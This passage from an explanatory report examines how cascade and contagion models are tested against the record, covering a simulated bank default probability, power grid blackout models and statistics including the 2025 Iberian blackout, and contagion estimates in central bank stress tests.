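Seven banks over nine years give 63 bank-years of experience. Suppose that none of the banks defaulted in that time, and that each had the same probability p of defaulting in any year, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^63:

| True annual default probability | Chance of no default in 63 bank-years |
|---|---|
| 0.43% | 76% |
| 0.7% | 64% |
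| 2% | 28% |
| 4.6% | 5% |

The last row gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. The record alone is therefore compatible with any default probability up to about 4.6 per cent, more than six times the model's headline figure. It also cannot distinguish 0.43 from 0.7 per cent, since a record with no defaults is likely under both. An 80 per cent chance of telling them apart, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would require roughly 5,000 bank-years of data, or more than 700 years of observing seven banks.

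Dependence between banks weakens the evidence further. If the seven banks always survived or failed together, the record would contain only nine independent observations, and the upper limit would rise to 28 per cent. The actual dependence lies somewhere between this case and full independence. Running the model every quarter adds little evidence, because the 37 one-year forecasts overlap.

### The comparison with market prices

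Since the default record is so short, Covi and Škrinjarić compare their results with default probabilities from StarMine, a commercial version of the Merton model that uses share prices. For the five of the seven banks with listed shares, StarMine's probability averaged 0.39 per cent from 2015 to 2023, and the simulated probability averaged 0.36 per cent before bank responses. Covi and Škrinjarić find this reassuring about their calibration.

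The simulation and StarMine agree less closely from year to year than their averages suggest. In 2015, the simulation gave 0.60 per cent and StarMine 0.20 per cent; in 2020, the simulation gave 0.48 per cent and StarMine 1.25 per cent. The absolute yearly gap averaged 0.22 percentage points, more than half of either average. The averages are also close partly because the simulated figure excludes bank responses. Share prices should reflect everything that could ruin a bank, including fire sales, so StarMine is better compared with the simulated probability after bank responses. That probability averaged 0.72 per cent, almost twice StarMine's average.

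Covi and Škrinjarić argue that share prices exaggerated the danger in 2020, partly because the Bank of England banned dividends that April. The ban made banks safer by keeping capital in them, but it also made their shares less attractive, which raised the default risk estimated with the Merton model. The explanation is plausible, but no defaults occurred that could show which estimate was closer.

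The two estimates are also only partly independent. Both depend heavily on the banks' leverage. The simulation's borrower default probabilities respond to the same economic news as share prices, and Covi and Škrinjarić acknowledge that these probabilities capture some market influence. The simulation uses Merton's idea of default as a random variable crossing a threshold. If that approach understates the risk of rare disasters, both estimates could be too low and still agree.

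They also measure different events. A bank breaches a capital limit before its assets fall below its debts, so the simulated probability should be noticeably higher than one from a Merton model. Similar averages may therefore mean that the simulation underestimates the risk or that StarMine overestimates it.

Recorded defaults elsewhere provide a more independent check. Close to 1 per cent of the financial institutions that Standard & Poor's rates worldwide defaulted per year in 2015–16, and 0.5 per cent in 2020–21, compared with simulated figures of 1.1 and 0.8 per cent. About 0.25 per cent of American commercial banks failed per year over the past decade. The simulation therefore seems to have roughly the right order of magnitude, but these records cover different firms, and they count actual defaults and bank failures, whereas the simulation counts breaches of a capital limit.

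## Testing power grid cascade models against recorded blackouts

Power grids fail often enough to test parts of a cascade model, whereas bank defaults are too rare to test a simulated default probability. One North American utility recorded 8,864 line outages in ten years, and companies across the continent reported several hundred large blackouts between 1984 and 2006. Modellers can compare simulated blackouts with these records.

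### How one lost line overloads the next

Electric power divides among all the available paths, and more of it takes the paths that impede it least. Suppose a power station sends 300 megawatts (MW) to a city over three identical lines. Each line carries 100 MW and can safely carry up to 140 MW. If lightning disconnects one, the other two immediately carry 150 MW each.

An overloaded line heats up and sags, and may touch a tree. Automatic switches may also disconnect the line to protect it. Either way the line "trips", meaning it stops carrying power. If a second of the city's three lines trips, the third has to carry all 300 MW, so it trips too and the city loses power. Operators can stop the cascade after the first outage by cutting off 20 MW of the city's demand, which brings the two remaining lines back to 140 MW each. Engineers call this load shedding, and they usually measure a blackout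 by how much demand goes unserved.

When a power line fails, its full flow shifts to other lines until someone sheds load, because a line has nothing like a bank's equity to absorb part of the loss. The next line to overload can be far from the first.

### The OPA model

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and colleagues developed OPA, a widely used cascade model. It takes its name from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. The model combines a fast cascade with a slow cycle of growth and repair. The cascade works as follows:

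1. Start the day with a set of power station outputs that meets demand.
2. Let each line fail at random with a small probability, p₀.
3. Recalculate the flows and adjust the power stations to relieve overloaded lines, shedding load only where nothing else works.
4. Let each line that was overloaded in step 3 fail with probability p₁.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no more lines fail. The load shed by then is the size of the blackout.

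In the slow cycle, demand grows by about 2 per cent a year, with random daily variation. When spare generating capacity falls below 20 per cent, the model adds more a year later. After each blackout, it raises the limits of the lines involved by 7 per cent. The simulation determines the grid's reliability through the balance between rising demand and these upgrades.

A run covers many simulated decades and produces a distribution of blackout sizes, the number of lines lost in each blackout, and the rate at which outages lead to further outages. These results describe a grid that keeps evolving, so they do not give the risk of a blackout on today's grid next month.

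### Fitting OPA to the western grid

In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (2019), Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues tested OPA on three increasingly detailed versions of the western North American grid. A bus is a point where lines, power stations or customers connect.

They tuned the parameters on the smallest version, running it for 200,000 simulated days, or about 550 years. For the larger versions, they reduced p₀ and p₁ in proportion to the number of lines and left everything else unchanged.

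| Network | Lines | Share of lines in tree-like branches | Chance that an overloaded line trips (p₁) | Match with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,553 buses | 2,114 | 11% | 3.0% | Good, after tuning |
| 2,504 buses | 3,345 | 19% | 1.9% | Good, with no further tuning |
| 19,402 buses | 22,113 | 56% | 0.28% | Poor |
| 19,402 buses, revised | 22,113 | 56% | 0.28%, or 0.028% on tree-like branches | Good, after more tuning |

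Carreras and colleagues compared three statistics: blackout size as a share of demand, the number of lines lost per blackout, and how outages propagated from stage to stage. They judged the match by comparing curves on graphs. The data on blackout size came from the whole western grid, but the data on line outages came from one utility, which they had to assume was typical.

The researchers chose the parameters to produce the match on the smallest network, so it is a fit rather than a prediction. Several combinations of parameters matched about equally well, so the records are not enough to identify one correct set. The 2,504-bus result is a better test, although that network closely resembles the smallest one.

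OPA matched the recorded blackouts very poorly on the most detailed network. The network's outer parts are tree-like, so many customers depend on a single route. An outage there always causes a blackout, which in OPA always leads to an upgrade. Carreras and colleagues confirmed this explanation by condensing the branches in three different ways, each of which restored the match. They then returned to the full network and divided p₁ by ten on the tree-like lines. A reduction makes physical sense, but they chose its size to fit the data. The revised model still needs to be tested on another grid or on later blackouts.

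*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) adds parameters for the effects of weather to the 1,553-bus model and reports a closer match on propagation, though extra parameters make a closer match easier to achieve. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) compares how far outages spread across the map, but leaves out repeat outages of the same line because OPA doesn't simulate them.

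Researchers also use OPA for purposes that these tests do not cover. *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph* (2025) cites the western results as evidence that the model works, then uses simulated cascades on a different network to study which component failures lead to which others. The western tests cover totals for a whole grid, which a model could reproduce while still being wrong about which lines are dangerous.

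### How heavy is the tail?

The records of blackout sizes come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to which companies report large disturbances. Many researchers describe the larger blackouts in these records with a power law:

share of blackouts larger than x ∝ x^(−k)

If the exponent k is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. With an exponent of 1.2 it is 16 times as rare, and with 0.82 only 7 times. If k is 1 or less, the average blackout size is infinite unless blackouts have a maximum size, which in practice is set by the size of the grid.

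*Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) and *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) both fitted a power law to NERC records from 1984 to 2006. They used a method by Clauset and colleagues that also estimates the size at which the power law starts. A goodness-of-fit value above about 0.1 means that the data are compatible with the law.

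| Grid | Exponent for load shed | Power law starts at | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America (Hines and colleagues) | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 1,012 MW | 0.84 |
| North America (Carreras and colleagues) | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 850 MW | 0.45 |
| Western grid (Carreras and colleagues) | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 260 MW | 0.68 |
| Eastern grid (Carreras and colleagues) | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 245 MW | 0.04 |

The two North American estimates agree closely, but they use largely the same blackouts. The data also needed adjustment. Hines and colleagues scaled older blackouts up for growth in demand, so that 300 MW in 1984 became 498 MW, and estimated missing sizes from the number of customers affected. Carreras and colleagues replaced the recorded sizes of four large western blackouts with higher figures from better sources.

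The eastern data fit a power law poorly. Carreras and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of large blackouts, but that explanation is doubtful. The eastern fit uses 204 blackouts, twice as many as the western one, and a larger sample makes a wrong curve easier to reject. A power law may hold in the East only for blackouts well above 245 MW.

Researchers also disagree about how strongly the records support a power law. Clauset and colleagues found only moderate support in a smaller set of NERC data. Their exponent for the number of customers affected was 1.3, compared with 1.14 in Hines and colleagues and 0.82 in Carreras and colleagues. Hines and colleagues claim strong support, partly because a power law fitted far better than a Weibull distribution, a common choice in reliability engineering. That result rules out a tail that thins as quickly as their fitted Weibull curve, but not other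 heavy-tailed curves such as the lognormal, which can look much like a power law over the range of sizes on record.

The exact curve matters little for some decisions. Carreras and colleagues calculated risk in the western grid as probability times cost. If cost rises in proportion to load shed, blackouts above 1,000 MW carry about 2.7 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If larger blackouts also last longer, the ratio is about 12. The second assumption is weaker because Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and duration. They warn, however, that the duration data are poor.

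### Estimating propagation from outage records

Researchers can also use the outage records to directly estimate the reproduction number R, the average number of further failures that one failure causes. If R stays below 1, cascades die out on average. Researchers can apply the same measure to failures among AI agents.

Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, studied nine years of records from a grid with about 200 lines. They started a new cascade after any gap of more than an hour between outages, and a new stage within a cascade after any gap of more than a minute. Of the 396 outages in 226 cascades, 296 occurred in the initial stage and 100 in later ones. Dividing the later outages by the total gives an R of about 0.25.

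They then used a branching process, in which each outage independently produces a random number of outages in the next stage, averaging R. Starting from the recorded initial outages, this model produced a distribution of cascade sizes that was statistically consistent with the observed one.

The method needs relatively little data because every small cascade helps to estimate R, whereas direct counting uses only the few large cascades that occurred. One year of records, about 25 cascades, gave an estimate of R with a standard deviation of 0.14. Ren and Dobson calculate that this estimate gives a more precise probability for cascades of more than five outages than nine years of direct counting. The advantage depends on knowing the distribution of initial outages and on the branching model being right.

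The analysis also left out about 260 outages from a two-day episode of electrical flashovers, possibly the most informative event, because the records lacked times. If nearly all of these outages had followed from earlier ones, R would have been about 0.55 instead of 0.25.

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, repeated the analysis on the 8,864 outages from the larger utility, which formed 5,227 cascades. They calculated R separately for each stage:

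| Stage | Outages | Outages per outage in the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6,254 | – |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |

After stage 4, R levels off at about 0.75, and its average over all stages is 0.29. A single R can be accurate for typical cascades, but using 0.29 throughout would badly underestimate the size of long, dangerous ones. Each outage at stage 4 leads to a total of 1.4 outages, including itself, if R is 0.29, and 4 if R is 0.75.

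A branching process with these rising values matched the observed distribution of cascade sizes well, but Dobson and Carreras estimated the values from the same records. The reason for the rise is also unclear. Earlier outages may weaken the grid, or the cascades that reach later stages may be those that happen during storms, when lines fail one after another anyway. Ren and Dobson stress that their model doesn't imply that one outage causes the next. An engineer trying to lower R would need to know which explanation is right.

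### Models that use only the shape of the network

Some researchers ignore the physics of power flow and study only which nodes are linked. In many of their models, a failed node's load passes to its nearest neighbours. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared this approach with a power-flow model of cascades. They removed up to ten nodes at a time from 40 areas of the eastern American grid and from a standard test network.

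The study used three measures. Two were based mainly on the shape of the network: the average distance between nodes, and connectivity loss, which is the average share of power stations that a node can no longer reach. The third was the size of the simulated blackout.

By all three measures, targeted attacks did more damage on average than random failures. But the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size across individual simulations was only 0.48, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. Many attacks that reduced connectivity by less than 10 per cent caused very large blackouts.

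The most damaging attack also depended on the measure. Attacks on nodes that lie on many shortest paths were worst by average distance, attacks on nodes with the most links were worst by connectivity loss, and attacks on nodes that carry the most power were worst in the power-flow model. Removing ten of those high-power nodes caused blackouts averaging 72 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random failures and 5 per cent for the nodes carrying the least power. An earlier study based on network shape, which drew attention from the US government and press, had claimed that attacks on low-load nodes could be disproportionately damaging.

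*Comparing Different Models for Investigating Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017) cites a finding that models based on network structure behave statistically like power-flow models under deliberate attack. This is compatible with the results of Hines and colleagues, since averages can agree while individual cases differ. But a planner deciding which substation to protect needs accurate results for individual cases. An important limit is that Hines and colleagues compared the simple models with another simulation, not with recorded blackouts.

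Comparisons between more detailed tools have a similar limit. If several tools give different answers on the same test system, at least some must be wrong, but the comparison cannot show which because a test system has no blackout history of its own. Carreras and colleagues note that a working group of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, is working on benchmarks and validation for cascade simulations.

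### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power shortly after 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The two countries lost 31,538 MW of load, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, slightly more than the 30,390 MW lost in the largest western American blackout in the NERC data. The size was therefore within the range that grids had already experienced, but the mechanism was new to Europe's continental grid.

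*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a cascade caused by excessive voltage. One cause of high voltage is too much reactive power, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while some generators and devices called shunt reactors absorb it.

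Earlier that day, operators had damped oscillations in the grid with measures that reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected shunt reactors when the voltage was low, and staff had to reconnect them manually, which took time. By 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Many renewable generators kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not respond to the rising voltage.

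Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, generators producing 355, 727 and 928 MW disconnected in three steps. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage further, which caused more generators to disconnect. Automatic load shedding could not stop the cascade. Within about four more seconds, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

OPA could not have produced this sequence because it uses a simplified power-flow calculation that treats voltage as constant and ignores reactive power. The power-flow model that Hines and colleagues compared with models of network shape uses the same simplification. In these models, a line trips during a cascade because it carries too much power, so reducing the flow makes the grid safer. In Spain, lighter flows increased the danger, so a line-overload model would have gotten even the direction of the effect wrong.

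A model that includes voltages could in principle represent the mechanism, but only if its inputs were accurate. ENTSO-E's panel found that many generators' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so a modeller who relied on the official settings would have simulated a grid unlike the real one. Overvoltage may also be a recurring problem, since Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had blamed it for a blackout in North Macedonia.

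### What a long record can estimate

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculate that estimating an event's probability to within a factor of two, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 11 occurrences. The western blackout frequencies reported by Carreras and colleagues show how far 22 years of data go by that standard:

| Blackouts larger than | Average number in 200 years | Number in 22 years |
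|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 243 | 27 |
| 5,000 MW | 45 | 5 |
| 10,000 MW | 18 | 2 |

The record contains enough blackouts above 1,000 MW to test models against, but too few of the largest ones. Carreras and colleagues give an average interval of 11 years between blackouts above 10,000 MW. That average is based on only two events, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for it runs from about 3 to 90 years.

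Extrapolation beyond the record is even less certain. Hines and colleagues estimate that a 100-year blackout in North America would be 186,000 MW, about six times the largest recorded western blackout. Changing their exponent by its stated error of 0.1 moves the estimate to roughly 125,000 or 300,000 MW.

Average blackout size is a poor summary. In the western grid it is about 1,500 MW, but Carreras and colleagues calculate that the average for a single year falls within 500 MW of that figure only 15 per cent of the time. They recommend reporting the whole distribution instead.

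A distribution of blackout sizes lets planners compare the risk of large and medium blackouts, and the dates and times of recorded blackouts can guide some decisions without any cascade model. Hines and colleagues found that blackouts were 3.9 times as frequent between 15:00 and 19:00 as between 23:00 and 2:00. In their example, doubling the number of operators halves the chance of a blackout. Doing this all day would cut expected losses by 50 per cent, while doing it only in the 12 riskiest hours would cut them by 34 per cent at half the cost.

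Modellers can test a model's predicted distribution of blackout sizes against a long record, at least up to sizes that have occurred often. They cannot use the record to forecast a particular blackout, which depends on the state of individual components at the time. After the blackout in western North America on 10 August 1996, grid authorities required generator tests to check the models that engineers used in detailed simulations. A presentation published by NASPI (2013), a North American group that promotes precise grid measurements, reports that the vast majority of those models needed revision.

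*Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement* (2020) describes the probability of a whole region or system shutting down as extremely difficult to model, because such events are very rare and each follows a different path. The study uses structured expert judgement instead.

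## How central banks have used network models in stress tests

Several central banks have added contagion models to their stress tests, although they have no record of bank failures comparable to the blackout data. In a stress test, a supervisor writes a scenario, such as a deep recession, and estimates how much capital each bank would have left at the worst point.

Official stress tests mostly measure only first-round losses. Aikman, Beale and colleagues (2023), in *Macroprudential Stress-Test Models*, describe the main American, British and European Union tests as focused on direct losses from lending, trading, operational failures and lawsuits. Most estimates of second-round losses come from staff research, which usually carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the institution's views. This research has produced most of the large loss estimates, but only the official tests can affect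 how much capital a bank must hold.

Some central banks had network tools before regular stress tests became common. The Austrian central bank built its Systemic Risk Monitor on Elsinger, Lehar and Summer's simulations, which combine common shocks with the clearing model. The Bank of England's RAMSI model used an economic forecast to project the largest British banks' balance sheets, then added interbank defaults and falling asset prices. The Bank of Canada later combined credit losses, withdrawals by short-term lenders and interbank losses in one framework. All three were mainly tools for monitoring risk.

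### The Bank of England's 2022/23 test

The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2023) reports how eight banks and building societies would fare in a severe recession with high inflation. British output falls by 5 per cent, house prices fall by 31 per cent and the Bank's interest rate rises to 6 per cent. The banks' combined core capital falls from 14.2 to 10.8 per cent of risk-weighted assets in the first year, still above the pass mark of 6.9 per cent.

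| Item | Effect on the core capital ratio, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Losses on loans | −4.1 |
| Temporary accounting relief | +0.7 |
| Trading losses | −1.5 |
| Higher risk weights and other changes in risk-weighted assets | −0.3 |
| Misconduct costs | −0.2 |
| Net interest income | +4.6 |
| Fees and commissions | +1.3 |
| Dividends, bonuses and similar payments | −0.3 |
| Operating expenses and taxes | −4.0 |
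| Other | +0.4 |
| Total | −3.4 |

The lines add up to the whole fall, and none of them is for contagion. The trading line does reflect trouble at other firms, since it includes losses on counterparties and changes in the value of contracts. But these losses follow from the Bank's market scenario, not from a calculation of how the eight banks would affect one another.

The Bank made that calculation separately, with a model of the loans and other claims between British banks, including banks outside the test. The model uses a mark-to-market rule like DebtRank's rather than a default cascade. The Bank reports that the resulting risk was low and well below its peak in the financial crisis, but gives no figure. The Bank acknowledges that the model covers only one, partial source of amplification.

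The published results show how large the missing contagion loss would have to be to make a bank fail the test. Barclays and Standard Chartered finished closest to the pass mark, each 1.7 percentage points above it. For Barclays, that margin was about £6 billion, based on its risk-weighted assets at the start. Barclays had less room on its leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures regardless of their risk. That ratio was 3.7 per cent against a pass mark of 3.3 per cent, so contagion would have had to destroy about a ninth of Barclays's remaining capital to make it fail. The Bank calls the contagion loss low, so it was probably smaller than that, though readers cannot check.

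By design, the test also left out cuts in lending and any additional run on the banks' funding. Banks had to assume that they would keep meeting demand for credit, so in the scenario lending to the British economy grew by more than 10 per cent over the five years. This assumption makes sense for the Bank's purpose, which is to find out whether banks have enough capital to keep lending in a recession, but it means the result cannot show what would happen if banks protected their capital by lending less.

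The Bank had used more models in the 2017 test. According to Aikman and colleagues, it applied three to the results: one for falls in the value of interbank claims, one that raised the cost of wholesale funding (borrowing from other firms and investors) as leverage worsened, and one for fire sales.

### From a test result to a capital requirement

No bank had to strengthen its capital as a result of the 2022/23 test or the next full test, in 2025. In the 2025 test, the core capital ratio of seven banks fell from 14.5 to 11.0 per cent (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2025). At the lowest point, the banks still had about £60 billion more capital than their minimum requirements plus the extra buffers for systemically important banks.

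That £60 billion is more than twice the £23 billion that fire sales add to a 1-in-100 loss in Covi and Škrinjarić's simulation. The comparison is rough because their shocks differ from the Bank's scenario and because one bank's spare capital cannot cover another's shortfall. But it suggests that fire sales on the scale of that simulation would not have changed the overall verdict.

According to the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), a bad stress test result does not automatically raise the capital that supervisors expect a bank to hold. The test is one of a range of inputs, and supervisors also consider how well the bank manages its risks and use their own judgement. A contagion estimate could therefore influence a bank's requirement without appearing in the published result.

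Judgement already has a large effect on the results. In 2022/23, Bank staff changed the projections the banks had submitted, which lowered the combined ratio by about 0.8 points at its worst. Most of the judgements the Bank lists concern loan losses, interest rates and expenses.

Contagion can also affect a test through the scenario. The Bank designed the 2025 market shock to be consistent with the findings of its 2024 exploratory exercise, which included firms other than banks. If forced sales by investment funds led the Bank to choose a larger fall in prices, the first-round figure would already include some of the second-round loss.

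### Estimates of losses between banks

The Bank's verdict of "low" fits the research on actual interbank exposures. Aikman and colleagues collected studies from four banking systems, all of which used supervisors' data instead of estimated tables:

| Banking system | Initial shock | Losses through claims between banks |
|---|---|---|
| Seven British banks, 2008 | Loss of 30 to 70% of equity | £20–140 billion |
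| Seven British banks, 2016 | Loss of 30 to 70% of equity | About zero |
| 1,710 German banks, 2013 | Lenders lose 15 points more on each defaulted mortgage | 0.5% of core capital |
| 26 large euro-area groups, 2015 | One bank's assets lose 1 to 12% | 0 to 0.2% off other banks' core capital ratios |
| 265 Brazilian institutions, 2008 | Failure of one institution | 47% of interbank assets |
| 265 Brazilian institutions, 2012 | Failure of one institution | 24% of interbank assets |

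The survey concludes that this kind of contagion has become much less dangerous since the crisis, because banks have more capital and smaller claims on one another. The British study, by Bardoscia and others, supports this most directly, since it applied the same model to the same banks over several years. Losses in the Brazilian study halved but remained large. That study assumed creditors recover nothing and measured losses against interbank assets only, so its figures are not comparable with those from the other studies.

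Changes in the estimated losses over time are more reliable than the estimate for any one year. For 2008, the British model estimates a loss of £140 billion if banks lose 70 per cent of their equity and creditors recover nothing from a failed bank. If creditors recover 80 per cent, the estimated loss is less than a fifth of that. The Bank of England used a version of this model in its 2017 stress test, so its choice of recovery rate could greatly affect the estimated loss if another crisis reduced banks' capital to 2008 levels.

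### Fire sales and the willingness to use capital

Fire-sale models produce much larger loss estimates, which vary much more from model to model. Their results depend on when a bank decides to sell, which assets it sells and how far the price falls.

Suppose a bank has assets of €100 billion and equity of €5 billion, so its leverage is 20, and it loses €1 billion. To return its leverage to 20, it must cut its assets from €99 billion to €80 billion by selling €19 billion and repaying debt. If each €10 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.1 per cent, other banks that hold €1,000 billion of the same assets lose €1.9 billion, almost twice the original loss. But if the bank sells only when its leverage exceeds 33, it sells nothing, because the loss has raised its leverage only to about 25.

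With a larger initial loss of €2.5 billion, both banks sell. The one with a fixed target sells €47.5 billion and the one with a limit of 33 sells €15 billion. Capital that a bank is willing to lose without reacting is called a usable buffer. The survey traces much of the disagreement between fire-sale studies to their assumptions about it:

| Study | Banks | When they sell | Initial shock | Fire-sale losses, share of core capital |
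|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and others | 90 European, 2011 | After any loss, to keep leverage constant | 40% of core capital | 245% |
| Duarte and Eisenbach | 100 American, 1999–2016 | Gradually, towards a target that varies | 1% off all assets | 22% on average |
| Cont and Schaanning | 51 European, 2016 | Only above a leverage limit | Up to 20% of core capital | Up to 50% |
| Coen and others | 7 British, 2016 | When they breach a requirement | 25 to 50% of core capital | Up to 10% |
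| Coen and others | 7 British, 2016 | When they breach a requirement | Withdrawals of up to 22% of the balance sheet | Up to 37% |

The 245 per cent results from assuming that banks keep selling, and prices keep falling, in proportion to the loss. It cannot be a forecast of shareholders' losses, because it is more than all the capital the banks had. Greenwood and his co-authors also assumed that banks could sell every kind of asset, including ordinary loans, at the same cost. When Cont and Schaanning applied shocks of the same size with their own rule, the average bank lost a third as much.

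The effect of a sale on prices is another uncertain input. Cont and Schaanning estimated it separately for each asset from its trading volume. In their model, a sale of 10 billion lowers the price by between 0.02 and 13.6 per cent, depending on the asset, so the same total sales can cause negligible or severe losses.

Coen and others let banks choose the cheapest way to meet their requirements, and found modest losses after loan defaults but large ones after withdrawals. The difference makes sense because a bank selling assets to improve a ratio can wait, but a bank that has run out of cash must sell immediately. A stress test without a run, like the British one, therefore omits the shock that causes the largest fire sales in this model.

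Duarte and Eisenbach's results may be more useful for tracking vulnerability over time. Their measure for the American system rose from about 12 per cent of capital in 2001 to 38 per cent in 2007. But they designed it after the crisis, so it has not yet predicted one.

### One bank-level result, two possible outcomes

*Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2020) uses one model to simulate how losses spread through defaults, asset sales that lower prices, withdrawals of funding, and margin calls (demands for more collateral). It starts from the results of the European Banking Authority's 2018 stress test, which covers first-round losses, and simulates what banks, investment funds and hedge funds might do next.

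Their main finding is that a bank-level test can give the same result whether the system is stable or unstable. In the fire-sale example, an ordinary stress test would show that the bank has €4 billion of equity left. If the bank accepts higher leverage, the episode ends there, but if it sells €19 billion of assets, the losses spread.

Defaults are the main contagion channel when investors can easily buy the assets being sold. When they cannot, asset sales become the main channel and make the others worse. Simulating all the channels together produced up to five times as many bank failures as simulating each one separately and adding up the failures.

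This is consistent with the earlier finding that adding up DebtRank losses from separate types of exposure overstates the total, because this result concerns bank failures and the earlier one concerns equity losses. Suppose a bank with equity of 5 would lose 3 through its debtors and 3 through falling prices. It survives either loss but not both, so the separate simulations show no failures and the combined one shows one. Adding the separate losses gives 6, but the combined loss is only 5 because the bank has no more equity to lose. Combining channels can therefore produce more failures but smaller total equity losses than adding up the results of separate simulations.

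Farmer and colleagues measure systemic risk as the average share of banks that fail in a systemic event, which they define as the failure of at least 5 per cent of the banking system. This measure does not give the probability of such an event. They had to assume how each type of firm reacts, but their findings held when they varied these reactions, the initial shock, the effect of sales on prices and the number of contagion channels. The direction of the effects is therefore fairly secure, but these checks cannot show which version of the model resembles the real financial system.

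They conclude from these results that supervisors who ignore amplification could severely underestimate the capital buffers that banks need. The Bank of England published the research as a staff working paper with the usual disclaimer, so the paper did not set any requirement.

The Bank has since begun looking for ways to make buffers easier to use. It reported in 2025 that cutting a buffer that regulators can release helped to support lending in the pandemic, but that banks were less willing to use their other buffers. Its argument relies on what banks did in the pandemic, not on simulated losses, but both point towards the same policy.

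Regulation can also affect which assets banks sell. According to the survey, a bank constrained by its risk-weighted ratio has a reason to sell risky assets first, because selling safe government bonds barely improves the ratio. If the leverage ratio is the constraint, selling either kind helps equally, so the bank can sell whatever is easiest. The leverage ratio is now the binding requirement for three of the seven major British banks. By this reasoning, those three would push down the prices of risky assets less in a fire sale, though nobody has tested this in a crisis.

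### The European Central Bank and the IMF

The European Central Bank published a stress-testing toolkit called STAMP€ in 2017, and in 2019 its economists published a test of how banks and the economy would affect each other. The second-round losses came mainly from lending, because in the model, banks short of capital lend less and charge more, which deepens the recession and increases their own losses. According to the survey by Aikman and colleagues, this feedback lowered euro-area output by 1.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of 2.4 per cent in the original scenario.

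That figure for the second-round effect depends on which lending cuts the ECB economists counted. Scenario writers base their recessions on past ones, in which banks cut lending. To avoid counting the same effect twice, the economists counted only "excessive" cuts, beyond what they judged the original scenario to include. The survey also questions the model's robustness, because many of its estimated relationships are statistically insignificant and it does not raise a bank's funding costs when the bank loses capital.

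According to the survey's text, capital ratios fall by less when banks can cut lending, but its summary table shows the opposite. The text is more plausible, since lending less shrinks a bank's assets, which are the denominator of the ratio.

ECB economists also developed CoMap, a model of contagion between euro-area banks that uses the banks' reports of large exposures. In its simulations, most losses came from defaulting borrowers, but far more banks failed because they ran out of cash than because they became insolvent. Müller's Swiss simulation gave a similar result. The economists suggested limiting how much a bank may borrow from any one lender, because some small and medium-sized banks depend on a few large ones. This was a research proposal and did not bind any bank.

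Other research on euro-area data compares the channels. Aldasoro and others found that most contagion losses come from banks holding the same assets, and only a minor share from claims between banks. Caccioli and others found that the Austrian banking system could withstand the failure of any single bank when losses spread only through defaults, but suffered much larger cascades when the banks also held a common asset. They had no data on these shared holdings, so they assumed that all the banks held one common asset, which probably exaggerates the effect.

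Gorpe and others tested how to set capital requirements, using a model of a network of 2,800 banking groups around the world, centred on the euro area. A bank in their model is in distress if it breaches its capital buffer and in default if it breaches its minimum requirement. Raising the buffer reduced defaults and losses by more than raising the minimum, but made distress more frequent. The definitions partly explain this, because raising the minimum also raises the level of capital at which a bank counts as in default, while raising the buffer does not.

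Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have built models in which banks and the economy affect each other. Krznar and Matheson estimate that in Brazil a 1 per cent fall in bank capital lowers credit by 6 per cent and output by 0.5 per cent. In Catalán and Hoffmaister's model of Indonesia, when banks can cut lending, the peak fall in their capital ratio is about 5 percentage points smaller, but output ends about 5 per cent lower than if they had kept lending. A supervisor who looked only at capital ratios would count the second-round effects as an improvement.

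### What practitioners conclude

Instead of modelling contagion, a supervisor could try to allow for it by making the scenario harsher. If amplification usually increases losses by 50%, a recession 50% more severe should produce about the same total. Catalán and Hoffmaister accept this for the system as a whole, but found that the distribution of losses between banks changed substantially even when the totals matched. A harsher scenario may therefore be enough to decide how much capital the whole system needs, but it is a poor way to decide which banks need more.

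Aikman and colleagues, several of whom have built network models, think the models are promising for comparing policies, though they find no simple lesson for policymakers about the shape of the network. They are much more cautious about the models' numerical estimates, which are very sensitive to assumptions. Most models also assume that banks follow fixed rules, although a new regulation might change how banks behave. This is a version of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Aikman and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial work before they can inform decisions about systemic risk.

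For now, they recommend using the models to explore what might happen. A supervisor can look for plausible assumptions under which contagion becomes severe, then ask which policy would most reliably prevent it.

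## Working backwards from a damaging outcome

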